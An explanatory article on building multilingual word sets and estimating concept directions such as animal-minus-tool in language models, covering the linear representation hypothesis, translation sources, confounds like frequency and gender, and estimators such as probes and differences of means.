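# Multilingual concept sets for testing whether language models share concept directions across languages

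## Concept directions and how they could differ between languages

A multilingual concept set is a list of concepts, often grouped into categories such as animals and tools, with a word for each concept in several languages. Researchers use these sets to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model represents each word as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. If *dog*, *chien* and 狗 name the same concept, the model may represent that concept in what their three vectors share and the language in how they differ. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) asked in *Separating Tongue from Thought* whether a model maps *cat* and *chat* to one internal representation or has a separate one for each language. With concept sets, researchers can test the narrower question of whether the direction from tool vectors to animal vectors is the same in every language.

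### Vectors inside a language model

A language model does not work on words directly. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In the usual design for text generation, each layer adds to a token's vector something it computes from that vector and those of the earlier tokens:

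h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + f_j(h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1))

Here h(i, j) is the hidden state of token i after layer j. Much of this research uses Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta with 32 layers. One word therefore has many hidden states, and researchers have to specify the layer when they make a claim about concept directions.

After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. Each token y has an unembedding vector, γ(y), which stays fixed after training. The token's score is the dot product of γ(y) with the final hidden state, λ(x), which depends on the input text x. The next-token probabilities are given by P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Researchers have looked for concept directions in both hidden states and unembedding vectors.

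Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, is the usual measure of whether they point the same way. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random vectors of 1,024 numbers typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, but Mathewson (2026) points out in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* that hidden states crowd into a narrow cone, which inflates the raw cosines even of unrelated words. A cosine is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from unrelated or mismatched words.

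Researchers can also find directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few components from a very large set. Each component, or SAE feature, has its own direction and a coefficient for how active it is. One well-known feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Unlike a concept direction, for which the researcher picks the concept before looking for the vector, an SAE feature comes out of training unlabelled, and someone has to work out afterwards what it represents.

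### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept as any factor that can change while everything else stays fixed, such as male versus female, and collect word pairs that differ only in that factor. The hypothesis holds for a concept if the difference vectors of all its pairs are roughly parallel. For example, *queen* minus *king* should point the same way as *woman* minus *man*, though the lengths may differ. They tested 27 concepts in the unembedding vectors of Llama 2 7B by comparing each pair's difference with the direction they obtained from the other pairs. For 26 concepts, the differences lined up better than those between random words. The exception was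 the relation between a thing and its parts.

The contrast between ANIMAL and TOOL is less tidy because *dog* has no counterpart among tools, and *dog* and *hammer* differ in much besides category. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the formal treatment to such concepts, which have no natural opposite. A researcher can average over many words so that the incidental differences largely cancel. In English, the average vector for *dog*, *horse* and *spider* minus the average for *hammer*, *axe* and *saw* gives one direction. The same subtraction gives a second direction in French, using *chien*, *cheval* and *araignée* and *marteau*, *hache* and *scie*, and a third in Chinese, using 狗, 马 and 蜘蛛 and 锤子, 斧头 and 锯子. If the linear representation hypothesis holds within each language, all three directions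 exist, but they may not be the same.

Theory gives some reason to expect languages to share concept directions, but does not guarantee it. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, study a simplified model of text in which every next token reflects a set of yes-or-no concepts. They prove that if the model's odds for one concept match its overall odds in the text, regardless of the other concepts, then that concept's difference vectors are parallel whatever values the others take (after removing a part of the space that the proof does not control). If language is one of those other concepts, the ANIMAL direction is shared across languages. But the conditions are demanding, since animals would have to be as common relative to tools in French text as in English text, and every combination of concepts would need its own token.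 A second theorem does not require matching odds, and shows that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, also pushes the difference vectors toward being parallel. However, it covers only contexts that determine that one concept and no others, and real text nearly always reveals its language.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples to the hypothesis, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle that no single direction can capture. They also point out that the proofs by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues cover only the last layer, so they don't support conclusions about the middle layers. The choice of concept can also decide the result. In one study from the survey, linear classifiers predicted the board state from the activations of a model trained on the game Othello.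 They reached only 62–75% accuracy when the pieces were labelled "black" or "white", but 99% when they were labelled "mine" or "yours". Similarly, if a test finds no ANIMAL direction, the model may just divide things differently, for example into living and non-living.

### A direction for French and a direction for animals

Whether "French rather than English" is a direction is a separate question from whether "animal rather than tool" is the same direction in French as in English. The first question concerns differences such as *roi* minus *king* and *reine* minus *queen*, which are both steps from English to French. The second concerns differences such as *queen* minus *king* and *reine* minus *roi*, which are both steps from male to female. Park and colleagues treat English-to-French as another concept, which can vary independently of gender.

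The evidence for language directions is fairly good, at least for European languages. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested 28 contrasts between pairs of Germanic and Romance languages in three models. Most contrasts had a stable direction that also fitted word pairs not used to estimate it, though the signal was weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. These results don't establish whether a concept direction such as ANIMAL minus TOOL is the same in Dutch and Swedish.

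The confusion is understandable, because for exact vectors the two questions have the same answer. If *roi* − *king* equals *reine* − *queen*, then rearranging the terms gives *reine* − *roi* = *queen* − *king*. For approximate agreement this breaks down badly. Take some invented vectors with three coordinates:

- *dog* = (1, 0, 0) and *hammer* = (−1, 0, 0)
- *chien* = (0, 1, 10) and *marteau* = (0, −1, 10)

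The steps from English to French are (−1, 1, 10) for the animal and (1, −1, 10) for the tool. Their cosine is 98/102, or about 0.96, which suggests a consistent language direction. But the step from tool to animal is (2, 0, 0) in English and (0, 2, 0) in French, and the cosine between those is 0. The gap between the languages is so large compared with the gap between the concepts that this complete mismatch barely lowers the first cosine.

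### Four accounts of the shared space

Suppose that both languages do have an ANIMAL-minus-TOOL direction. At least four arrangements are possible.

| Account | Positions of translated words | Directions between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| One shared, neutral direction | *Chien*, *dog* and 狗 lie in the same place, and no language is the reference point | The same in every language |
| Shared direction plus a language offset | *Chien* lies at *dog* plus a shift common to all French words | The same in every language |
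| Separate directions that a linear map can align | *Chien* may lie anywhere, so long as one map carries French words to their English equivalents | Different, possibly perpendicular; the same map carries one to the other |
| English-centred space | *Chien* and 狗 both lie near *dog*, and nearer to it than to each other | French and Chinese directions approximate the English one |

The first account, in its strict form, is probably false. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) took 400,000 sentences, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French versions, and averaged the token vectors of each sentence in Llama 3.2 1B. The sentences fell into three clear clusters by language, even in layer 8, where earlier work had argued that language-specific information is weaker. Sentences with the same meaning were therefore in different places. The second account could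 still be true, because three clusters can have the same internal layout.

Mathewson writes that second account as the sum of a grand mean, a part for the concept, a part for the language, and a residual for that word in that language. Subtracting the vector for *marteau* from the vector for *chien* cancels the language part, which is why languages can share a concept direction even when the words' positions differ. The residuals do not cancel, and in Mathewson's test of a Meta translation model they made up about 30% of the variance, so the sum without them is an approximation. Other work also separates out a language part. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) found that languages occupy similar subspaces once each language's mean is removed, and that shifting vectors by those means was enough to induce predictions in a different language. *ReCoVeR the Target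 Language* (2025) subtracts the average over all languages from one language's average hidden state and uses the difference to change the language in which a model writes.

If the invented vectors for *chien* and *marteau* are now (1, 0, 10) and (−1, 0, 10), the French and English directions from tool to animal are identical. However, the raw cosine similarity of *chien* is 0.98 with *marteau* and only 0.10 with *dog*. Someone who checked only the nearest word would conclude that the model shares nothing between the languages.

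An offset can also point partly along the concept direction. If every French word moves another 3 units along the first coordinate, *marteau* ends up at 2, further towards ANIMAL than *dog* at 1. The direction is still shared, but a cut-off that separates animals from tools in English would misclassify *marteau* as an animal. Dumas and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement that prevents this, in which concept and language occupy perpendicular subspaces and each can change without affecting the other. Under their alternative hypothesis, entanglement, a concept's representation always depends on its language.

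On the third account, the languages share a layout but not directions. In the first set of invented vectors, for example, a quarter turn and a shift carry the English pair exactly onto the French one. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) tests this possibility by learning a map from 3,000 translated concepts and comparing how often the nearest English vector is the right translation before and after the mapping. *Are Structural Concepts Universal in Transformer Language Models?* (2023) applies a similar fit to word classes such as nouns and verbs. It also uses a method that needs no map, which computes the similarities among the classes within each language and checks whether the two tables of similarities agree. Alignment between languages was well above the baselines.

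The English-centred account differs in kind because it describes what the shared space is organised around. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) adopts it as a working assumption, citing earlier studies, and shows that hidden states from five languages start apart in the first layers of a Llama 3 model and converge towards the middle. Convergence alone fits a neutral space equally well. Some sign of English in comparisons between other languages would distinguish the two accounts. The distances in the table are one such sign, and traces of English ambiguity would be another. For example, English *bat* means both an animal and a piece of sports equipment, for which French has separate words, *chauve-souris* and *batte*. In an English-centred space, *chauve-souris* might therefore lean slightly towards TOOL. The account can also be combined with an offset, and a model could fit one description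 in its middle layers and another near the output.

### Equal positions, equal directions and alignable spaces

The strongest geometric claim is that equivalent words have equal positions. If each French word lies exactly where its English equivalent does, the difference between any two French words equals the difference between their English equivalents. Equal differences don't imply equal positions, because shifting every French word by the same amount leaves the differences unchanged. If all the differences match in length and direction, a constant shift is enough to align the two spaces. But spaces that can be aligned need not share any direction. These implications hold only for whole spaces, so if the languages match on the direction separating ANIMAL from TOOL, their directions for other concepts may still differ.

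*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) offers a general way to think about this ranking. It argues that "linear representation" is a family of claims, each depending on which transformations count as only changes of description. Rotations and shifts preserve distances and angles, while uniform stretching preserves only angles. An arbitrary invertible linear map can change both, but it keeps parallel lines parallel. The same reasoning applies to two languages inside one model, where a successful match proves less if the test allows more kinds of transformation between them.

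Alignability still constrains the two languages' word vectors. In *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, Peng, Stevenson and colleagues (2020) prove that the map between two languages' word vectors is affine (a linear map plus a shift) exactly when it preserves analogies. If *king* − *man* equals *queen* − *woman* in English, the French counterparts must satisfy the matching equation. One half of the proof is short, since the shift cancels in any difference. For the other half, they move the origin so that the map sends zero to zero, then show that a map that preserves equal differences must also preserve sums and multiples. The theorem requires parallel differences within each language but does not require English differences to be parallel to French ones, which is what separates the third account from the second.

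A small concept set can make alignment look better than it is. With hidden states of 1,024 numbers, an unrestricted linear map can send up to 1,024 linearly independent word vectors exactly onto any targets, including a shuffled list of translations. A perfect fit on a hundred concepts is therefore not evidence of alignment. Researchers need to either test the map on words they didn't use to fit it or restrict the map, for example to rotation and scaling.

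Comparing concept directions by cosine has a weakness, because training does not determine one correct way to measure angles. Park and colleagues show that applying any invertible linear map to the unembedding vectors, with a compensating change to the final hidden states, leaves every output probability the same but can change the angles between vectors. They propose a measure in which concepts that vary freely, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. Lee and colleagues caution that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that the rescaling behind the measure can itself make vectors perpendicular. Exactly parallel directions stay parallel under any such map, so whether two languages share the same direction does not depend on the measure. However, if the French and English ANIMAL directions have a cosine of 0.6, another equally legitimate measure could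 give a higher or lower value.

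## Choosing the concepts and their translations

An error in a word list can be mistaken for a property of the model. If one of the French animal words is a mistranslation, or the tool words are all rarer than the animal words, the measured direction shifts for reasons unrelated to how the model encodes animals. Researchers therefore start by choosing concepts, finding words for them in each language, settling which sense each word should have, and collecting synonyms. They then remove unsuitable items, put the words into sentences if the test requires it, and ideally have native speakers check the result.

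### Concepts and categories

Many sets start from a Swadesh list, a basic vocabulary that the linguist Morris Swadesh designed in the 1950s for comparing languages. Nearly every language has words for its roughly 100 to 200 meanings, such as *water*, *eye* and *die*, and languages rarely borrow these words. But the list suits some contrasts much better than others. The 207-item version has *dog*, *fish*, *bird*, *snake*, *worm* and *louse*, but the closest it has to tools are *rope* and *stick*, so it is no use for estimating an ANIMAL-minus-TOOL direction.

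Dumas and colleagues took 200 picturable words from Basic English, a simplified vocabulary with many words for everyday objects. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* takes its nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense and arranges the senses from general to specific. The paper leaves out the top five levels, where the concepts are very broad.

Category labels can mislead. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, sorted 207 Swadesh concepts into four domains. The one they call Socio-Cultural includes *green*, *heavy*, *rope* and *squeeze*, which have no obvious connection with society or culture. Their second classification, built with the help of published databases, put 22 of the concepts in a different domain. For example, it moved the numerals *one* to *four* to the grammatical domain, but not *five*.

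### Where the translations come from

Wiktionary has Swadesh lists for many languages, and Wang and colleagues downloaded 82 of them. Mathewson used 101 Swadesh concepts in 135 languages. No other source covers so many languages with so little work, but each entry is based on a short English gloss that may have several meanings.

Wordnets also exist for other languages, and the Open Multilingual Wordnet project links them by giving each sense one identifier. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* kept the senses that had a noun in all of English, French, Romanian, Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Thai, which left 4,397 concepts. Words that share an identifier have the same sense, but they aren't always the usual words for it. The French entry for *purchase* is *emplette*, a dated word for what most speakers call *achat*. The Japanese entry for *lizard* is リザード (*rizādo*), borrowed from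 English, although the everyday word is *tokage*. A model may have seen such words too rarely to represent them well.

BabelNet merges wordnets with Wikipedia and other resources, and covers hundreds of languages. The word2word lexicon contains likely translations extracted from matched film and television subtitles. Researchers can also use a language model, as Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) did in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* when they had GPT-4o write ten sentences for each of 72 words in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin.

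| Source | Size | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Swadesh lists | 207 concepts in 82 languages (Wang and colleagues); 101 in 135 (Mathewson) | Glosses with no stated sense, such as *bark*; hardly any tools |
| Linked wordnets | 4,397 noun concepts in 7 languages | Rare or dated words in place of the usual one; few concepts common to many languages |
| BabelNet | Hundreds of languages; Dumas and colleagues looked up 200 words | Synonym sets that include narrower words; gaps in some languages |
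| word2word | 3,564 language pairs | No sense labels; words that merely tend to occur together in dialogue |
| Language model | 72 words in 5 languages (Schut and colleagues) | Narrower words, words from the wrong language, unnatural sentences |

### Fixing the sense and collecting synonyms

Ambiguous glosses measurably lower a concept's similarity across languages. In Mathewson's ranking of concepts by how similar their words are across languages, *bark*, *lie* and *fly* came near the bottom. *Bark* can belong to a tree or a dog, and a translator given only "bark" can't tell which is meant. Sense labels differ even between established lists, as Wang and colleagues found for *child*, *skin*, *smell*, *turn*, *rain* and *burn* when they matched the Wiktionary concepts to a similar published list. *Child*, for instance, can mean a young person or somebody's offspring of any age. The remedy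 is to write a definition and an example for each concept before looking for translations.

Even with a fixed sense, one word per language is often the wrong number. Schut and colleagues published a table of the words that their sentences use for each concept, and it shows several kinds of mismatch:

- Under *animal*, the German column has *Tier* but also *Haustier*, which means "pet". The Dutch sentences have the same problem, since one of them describes a farm with every type of *huisdier*.
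- Under *brother*, the Mandarin column has 哥哥 (older brother), 弟弟 (younger brother) and 兄弟 (brothers). The everyday words force a speaker to specify the relative age, which English leaves open.
- Under *goal*, German has both *Tor*, which a footballer scores, and *Ziel*, which is an aim.
- Under *sea*, French has *mer* and, inexplicably, *zoo*. Under *drink*, it has the Dutch word *drinken*.

These mismatches need different treatment. *Zoo* and *drinken* are mistakes and should be deleted, while *goal* needs a narrower definition. *Haustier* is a correct German word, but it expresses a different concept. The mismatch for *brother* can't be corrected. Averaging the vectors for 哥哥 and 弟弟 gives a point between two meanings, which may or may not be where the model's vector for a word meaning "brother of any age" would lie. It is safer to drop the concept from a test of shared directions.

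True synonyms should stay in the set. Dumas and colleagues replaced an earlier study's single GPT-4 translations with synonym sets from BabelNet, because a model that answers *boutique* for SHOP is as correct as one that answers *magasin* or *commerce*. Accepting only one of these would have counted some correct answers as failures. But larger sets are also more likely to include inexact synonyms, such as *Kater* (tomcat) in their German set for CAT. This does little harm when scoring answers, but averaging over *Katze* and *Kater* would shift the German vector towards MALE.

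### One word for two concepts

A language colexifies two concepts when it uses one word form for both. English *bark* colexifies the covering of a tree and the sound of a dog, and Serbian *drvo* colexifies TREE and WOOD. The term applies whether the meanings are related or share a form by coincidence. CLICS, the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications, records such pairs across thousands of languages. Mathewson looked up all 5,050 pairs that 101 concepts can form. Of these, 201 were colexified in at least three language families and 3,258 in none.

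Colexification matters most when one word names concepts on both sides of the contrast being tested. If a word names both an animal and a tool, its vector may fall between the two categories, which would shorten or tilt the estimated direction. A word that means both TREE and WOOD would do little harm in a test of animals against tools. Researchers can use CLICS to find risky pairs in advance, but they still need to check the languages in their study, because a colexification that is rare worldwide may occur in one of them.

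CLICS can also help interpret results. In Mathewson's test, frequently colexified concepts had similar vectors even in languages that use separate words for them. Some similarity between two concepts therefore reflects a connection that many languages make, and is not necessarily a fault in the word list.

### Do translations have the same neighbours?

Two words in different languages can name the same thing and still relate differently to the rest of their vocabularies. Wang and colleagues tested how far these relations agree across languages. They fed isolated words to mBERT and XLM-R-large, two older multilingual models that turn text into vectors but don't generate text. After removing faulty items, they had 196 concepts in 81 languages, which form 3,240 language pairs.

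For each word, they averaged the last-layer vectors of its tokens, and where the list gave several words for a concept, they averaged those too. They then subtracted the language's mean vector and measured the cosine between every two concepts within the language. This gives 19,110 concept pairs per language, which can be ranked from most to least similar. The dissimilarity of two languages is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the rank correlation between their rankings. It is 0 if both languages order the pairs identically and 1 if the orders are unrelated.

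The average dissimilarity was 0.910 in mBERT and 0.932 in XLM-R-large, which means the correlations were only about 0.09 and 0.07. Wang and colleagues shuffled the concept labels 2,000 times, and every shuffle matched worse than the real labels, so the correlations were not just noise. Still, the similarities among concepts in one language predicted very little about those in another.

The Socio-Cultural domain agreed best, with a dissimilarity of 0.874 in mBERT, and the domain of nature and motion agreed worst, with 0.924. XLM-R-large showed a similar gap, at 0.922 and 0.977. Customs vary more from place to place than dogs do, but the Socio-Cultural domain also includes numerals, colours and opposites such as *big* and *small*, whose relations to one another are tightly structured. The gap also held under the second classification. When Wang and colleagues sampled the same number of concepts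 from each domain in mBERT, Socio-Cultural still agreed better than nature and motion in 90% of samples, but the full order of the four domains stayed the same in only a third.

The correlation of 0.09 is not a reliable measure of how much translations differ in meaning, because wrong list entries and poor representations of languages with little training text also lower it. The results also depend on the layer. In a supplementary check on mBERT, the Socio-Cultural dissimilarity was about 0.83 in the middle layers and 0.87 in the last. More distantly related languages were more dissimilar in all four domains. This fits real differences in meaning, but it could also reflect spelling, because the measure of relatedness compares the forms of basic words, and related languages share spellings that the model can pick up. Wang and colleagues tested no speakers, and they acknowledge that the link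 between these vectors and human judgments has not been established.

The study's results make it unsafe to assume that translation equivalents have identical meanings. A low similarity between a French and a Chinese vector might be due to the languages, the model or the word list, and we can't tell which from the vectors alone. Category directions are averages over words, so errors affect them less than they affect individual words, unless the errors all point the same way.

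### Matching the two categories

Matching the categories on properties such as word frequency is meant to prevent errors that point the same way in every language. Suppose the animal words in a set are more common than the tool words in every language, and the model encodes word frequency along one direction that all its languages share. The ANIMAL-minus-TOOL vectors would then agree across languages even if the model had no shared direction for animals. Adding more languages wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would have the same frequency difference.

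*Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* compares abstract and physical nouns. With Llama 2 13B and French, the fitted map found the right English word for 63% of abstract concepts but only 50% of physical ones. The abstract words were also more common, with a median of 12,787 occurrences in English Wikipedia compared with 5,122, so the gap does not necessarily show that abstract concepts are more universal. The paper attributes the gap to frequency, but this explanation is plausible rather than tested because the comparison was not rerun with words matched for frequency.

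Researchers can match frequency by pairing each animal with a tool that is about as common, or by choosing words so that the two categories have similar average frequencies. The counts should come from each language separately. Wang and colleagues used English frequencies for all their languages in a supplementary analysis, but English frequencies cannot correct for a word that is common in English and rare in Thai.

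Part of speech needs the same care because verbs, nouns and pronouns are used differently in text. The problem is easy to miss in English, where *hammer* and *fish* can each be a noun or a verb. Concreteness, or how directly people can perceive what a word names, is easy to match between animals and tools. Matching it is much harder for a contrast such as EMOTION minus OBJECT, because the difference in concreteness is part of the difference in meaning.

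Word lists matched on one property can still differ on another. Mathewson compared concrete nouns from the Swadesh list with other concrete nouns whose spellings overlapped equally little across languages. The Swadesh nouns had more similar vectors, but they were also shorter and took fewer tokens, which accounted for much of the greater similarity.

### Bare words or carrier sentences

A researcher can give the model a word on its own or in a carrier sentence, a fixed frame with a slot for the word. Without the sentence, both the word's language and its sense may be ambiguous. The sentence resolves these ambiguities but adds other information.

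Mathewson tested the same words both on their own and in a carrier sentence. The carrier sentence was always the English "I saw a ___ near the river", even when the word in the slot was French or Thai, and Mathewson used only the vectors of that word. The share of variance explained by language fell from 25.7% for bare words to 3.8% in the sentence, while the share explained by concept rose from 44.7% to 64.4%. Some of this agreement across languages comes from the carrier sentence, because the model mixes the same English context into every word. The ranking of concepts changed much less, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two conditions. An English carrier sentence is therefore tolerable for ranking concepts, but a poor choice for testing whether the shared space is organised around English.

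Researchers can instead place each word in a sentence in its own language. Schut and colleagues provide ten such sentences for each word, so a researcher can average over contexts. But the sentences are not translations of one another, so part of the difference between the resulting vectors may come from their settings. For *animal*, the English example is about a zoo, the French one about a lion in the savannah and the Mandarin one about a forest.

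A translated sentence frame keeps the setting constant but may reveal the category. Mandarin normally puts a classifier between a number and a noun, and it is 把 for most hand tools but 只 for many animals. In the Mandarin version of "I see a ___", the classifier would therefore reveal whether an animal or a tool was coming. In Serbian, the noun's ending can reveal the category, because masculine nouns for living things change form in this frame (*pas*, "dog", becomes *psa*) while those for objects don't (*čekić*, "hammer", stays *čekić*).

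Context meant to settle a word's sense also has to come before the word. In a text-generating model, "near the river" in "I saw a ___ near the river" comes too late to influence the word in the slot. This doesn't apply to Mathewson's translation model, whose encoder reads the whole sentence at once.

Native speakers should check the sentences as well as the words. Schut and colleagues had them review and correct the GPT-4o output, and published both versions. One of the faulty Dutch sentences described a bouquet of "live" roses, which is grammatical but not something a Dutch speaker would write. A researcher who doesn't speak the language would find errors like this hard to catch.

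### What the filters leave out

Nearly every filter favours common nouns and languages with plenty of text. Wang and colleagues began with the languages in mBERT's training data and removed those whose Wikipedia was mostly machine-written or that lacked the necessary metadata. They later dropped Javanese because more than half of its word vectors were identical. Mathewson dropped six languages whose vectors were extreme outliers, including Tibetan, Sanskrit and Kanuri. These exclusions are reasonable because a broken vector carries no information about meaning, but they remove the languages that the model handles worst, so the remaining ones probably make its concepts look more universal than they are.

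Requiring every concept to be usable in every language also shrinks the concept set. Wang and colleagues dropped a concept from all languages if its vector was unusable in any one of them. They lost *moon* and *star* because of Thai, and *at*, *in*, *with*, *and* and *because* due to Japanese. With wordnets, the losses grow quickly as languages are added, and *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* uses only seven languages because more would have left too few concepts.

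Restricting a set to picturable things excludes most verbs and all abstract ideas. Dumas and colleagues note that they studied only very simple concepts and none specific to one language, such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. Filtering concepts by their tokens shrinks a set further. The first patching experiment by Dumas and colleagues has 200 pairs of prompts, but they use only 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. Having native speakers check the translations also introduces a bias, because reviewers are easier to find for French than for Kanuri.

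### A worked set of animals and tools

Suppose a researcher wants words for six animals and six tools in English, French, Serbian and Chinese, for use with a text-generating model. Serbian is written in two scripts, so each Serbian word needs both spellings.

| English | French | Serbian | Chinese | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | *chien* | *pas* / пас | 狗 | Clear in a sentence, but not as a bare word: *pas* is also French for "not" |
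| *horse* | *cheval* | *konj* / коњ | 马 | The ordinary word for the same animal in all four languages |
| *spider* | *araignée* | *pauk* / паук | 蜘蛛 | Less common than *dog*, so closer to the tools in frequency |
| *fox* | *renard* | *lisica* / лисица | 狐狸 | Feminine in Serbian, which helps to balance gender |
| *bee* | *abeille* | *pčela* / пчела | 蜜蜂 | Clear if the Chinese is 蜜蜂; the shorter 蜂 also covers wasps |
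| *goat* | *chèvre* | *koza* / коза | 山羊 | Clear if the Chinese is 山羊; the shorter 羊 also covers sheep |
| *hammer* | *marteau* | *čekić* / чекић | 锤子 | A typical tool with one ordinary word in each language |
| *axe* | *hache* | *sekira* / секира | 斧头, 斧子 | The two Chinese words are interchangeable, so their vectors can be averaged |
| *saw* | *scie* | *testera* / тестера | 锯子 | Clear in a sentence, but not as a bare word: *saw* is also the past tense of *see* |
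| *shovel* | *pelle* | *lopata* / лопата | 铁锹 | Clear if the Chinese is 铁锹; 铲子 can also be a kitchen spatula |
| *broom* | *balai* | *metla* / метла | 扫帚, 扫把 | Two Chinese synonyms to average |
| *screwdriver* | *tournevis* | *odvijač* / одвијач, *šrafciger* / шрафцигер | 螺丝刀 | A formal and a colloquial Serbian word to average |

Several obvious candidates fail:

- *Mouse* is also a computer device in English, French (*souris*) and Serbian (*miš*), which pulls an animal towards the tools. Chinese 老鼠 avoids that problem but covers rats too.
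- *Crane* and French *grue* both name a bird and a lifting machine.
- *Rabbit* has no exact match in everyday Chinese, where 兔子 covers rabbits and hares.
- *Wrench* is *clé* in French and *ključ* in Serbian, and both words also mean "key".
- *Scythe* goes wrong in all three translations. French *faux* also means "false", Serbian *kosa* also means "hair", and Chinese 镰刀 is also a sickle.

*Wolf* (*loup*, *vuk*, 狼) doesn't have this problem, but it is masculine in both French and Serbian. If it replaced *goat*, four of the six Serbian animals would be masculine and four of the six tools feminine, so the Serbian ANIMAL-minus-TOOL direction would partly be a direction from feminine to masculine. With *goat*, the Serbian animals and both French categories each have three masculine and three feminine words, but the Serbian tools still have four feminine words and two masculine ones.

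"This is a ___" works better as the carrier sentence than "I see a ___". The Serbian version, *Ovo je ___*, keeps every noun in its dictionary form, and the Chinese version, 这是___, needs no classifier. French and English still require the right article (*un* or *une*, *a* or *an*). The carrier sentence also makes clear that a noun is coming, which rules out the verb readings of *saw*, *hammer* and *shovel*. A bare-word version of the set should leave out *dog* and *saw*, which leaves five words in each category.

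Word frequency is the main remaining weakness. *Dog* and *horse* are probably much more common than any of the six tools, and no tool is common enough to pair with them. The researcher can re-estimate the direction without these two animals. If the agreement between languages drops sharply, frequency may have produced part of the original agreement, although some of the drop could be chance because only four animals remain.

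## Estimating a concept direction in each language and comparing the results

The researcher runs every word in the list through the model, computes an ANIMAL-minus-TOOL direction for each language, and measures how similar the directions are. Several choices in the formulas can change the result. Translated word lists also have a built-in bias that can make languages appear to share a category direction when the model has none.

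### Three ways to estimate a direction

The simplest estimator is the difference of means. Let h(w) be the hidden state of word w at a chosen layer, and suppose a language has n animal words a₁, …, aₙ and n tool words t₁, …, tₙ. Then

d = (1/n) Σ h(aᵢ) − (1/n) Σ h(tᵢ)

If a word has several tokens, the researcher must first pick one token's hidden state or average them.

In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) applied this estimator to whole texts for seven concepts, including fairness and harmfulness, in 16 languages. One of their harmfulness pairs is a request for a tutorial on making breakfast and a request for one on making a bomb. For each pair, they subtracted the last token's hidden state in one text from that in the other, then averaged these differences over all pairs. When the groups are the same size, this average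 equals the difference of means, so the result doesn't depend on how items are paired, such as whether *dog* is paired with *hammer* or with *broom*.

Pairing does matter in a variant from *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025). The variant scales each difference to length 1 before adding them, so that a few long differences can't dominate the result. This suits concepts with natural pairs, such as truthful and untruthful versions of a statement. Animals and tools have no natural pairs, so a researcher who uses the variant for them should check that other pairings give a similar direction.

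The second estimator uses unembedding vectors, the fixed vectors with which the model scores possible next tokens. For n word pairs that differ only in the concept, such as *king* and *queen*, Park and colleagues compute

g = (1/n) Σ [γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))]

where yᵢ(0) is the male word and yᵢ(1) the female one. This requires no carrier sentence and no choice of layer, but it works only for words that are single tokens. Llama 2 splits *princess* into *prin* and *cess*, so the word has no unembedding vector of its own. After Park and colleagues removed such words, they had 11 pairs for male and female and only four for pronouns and possessives. Some of the remaining tokens do double duty. For example, the token for French *est* ("east") also begins English words such as *estuary*. Nguyen and Leng add that a pair can differ in more than one way, since *king* and *queen* also have different first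 letters and different ranks in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of such accidents.

A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples. It estimates the probability that a hidden state belongs to an animal word as

P(animal | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the probabilities fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The concept direction is w. Like a linear map fitted to a small concept set, a probe needs testing on words outside its training set. A probe trained on Llama 2 7B hidden states, which have 4,096 numbers each, can almost always separate 20 words perfectly, however the researcher labels them.

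### Why probes and differences of means disagree

The difference of means, d, describes how far apart the categories are. A probe also accounts for how much the words vary within each category, and gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. If both categories are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the ideal probe weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹d. For example, suppose d = (1, 3) and the words have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second. The ideal weights are then proportional to (1, 1/3), and their cosine with d is only 0.6, even though both vectors describe the same two categories.

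*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that reads it out. Two different features can also have nearly the same representation direction. The paper shows that neither happens if all these vectors have lengths close to 1.

Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the two vectors transform when the coordinates change. If an invertible matrix A changes every hidden state from h to Ah, the difference of means d becomes Ad, but the probe weights w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to give the same predictions. The two are therefore different kinds of object, although both are lists of 4,096 numbers. A cosine between them makes sense only after the researcher has chosen how to measure angles.

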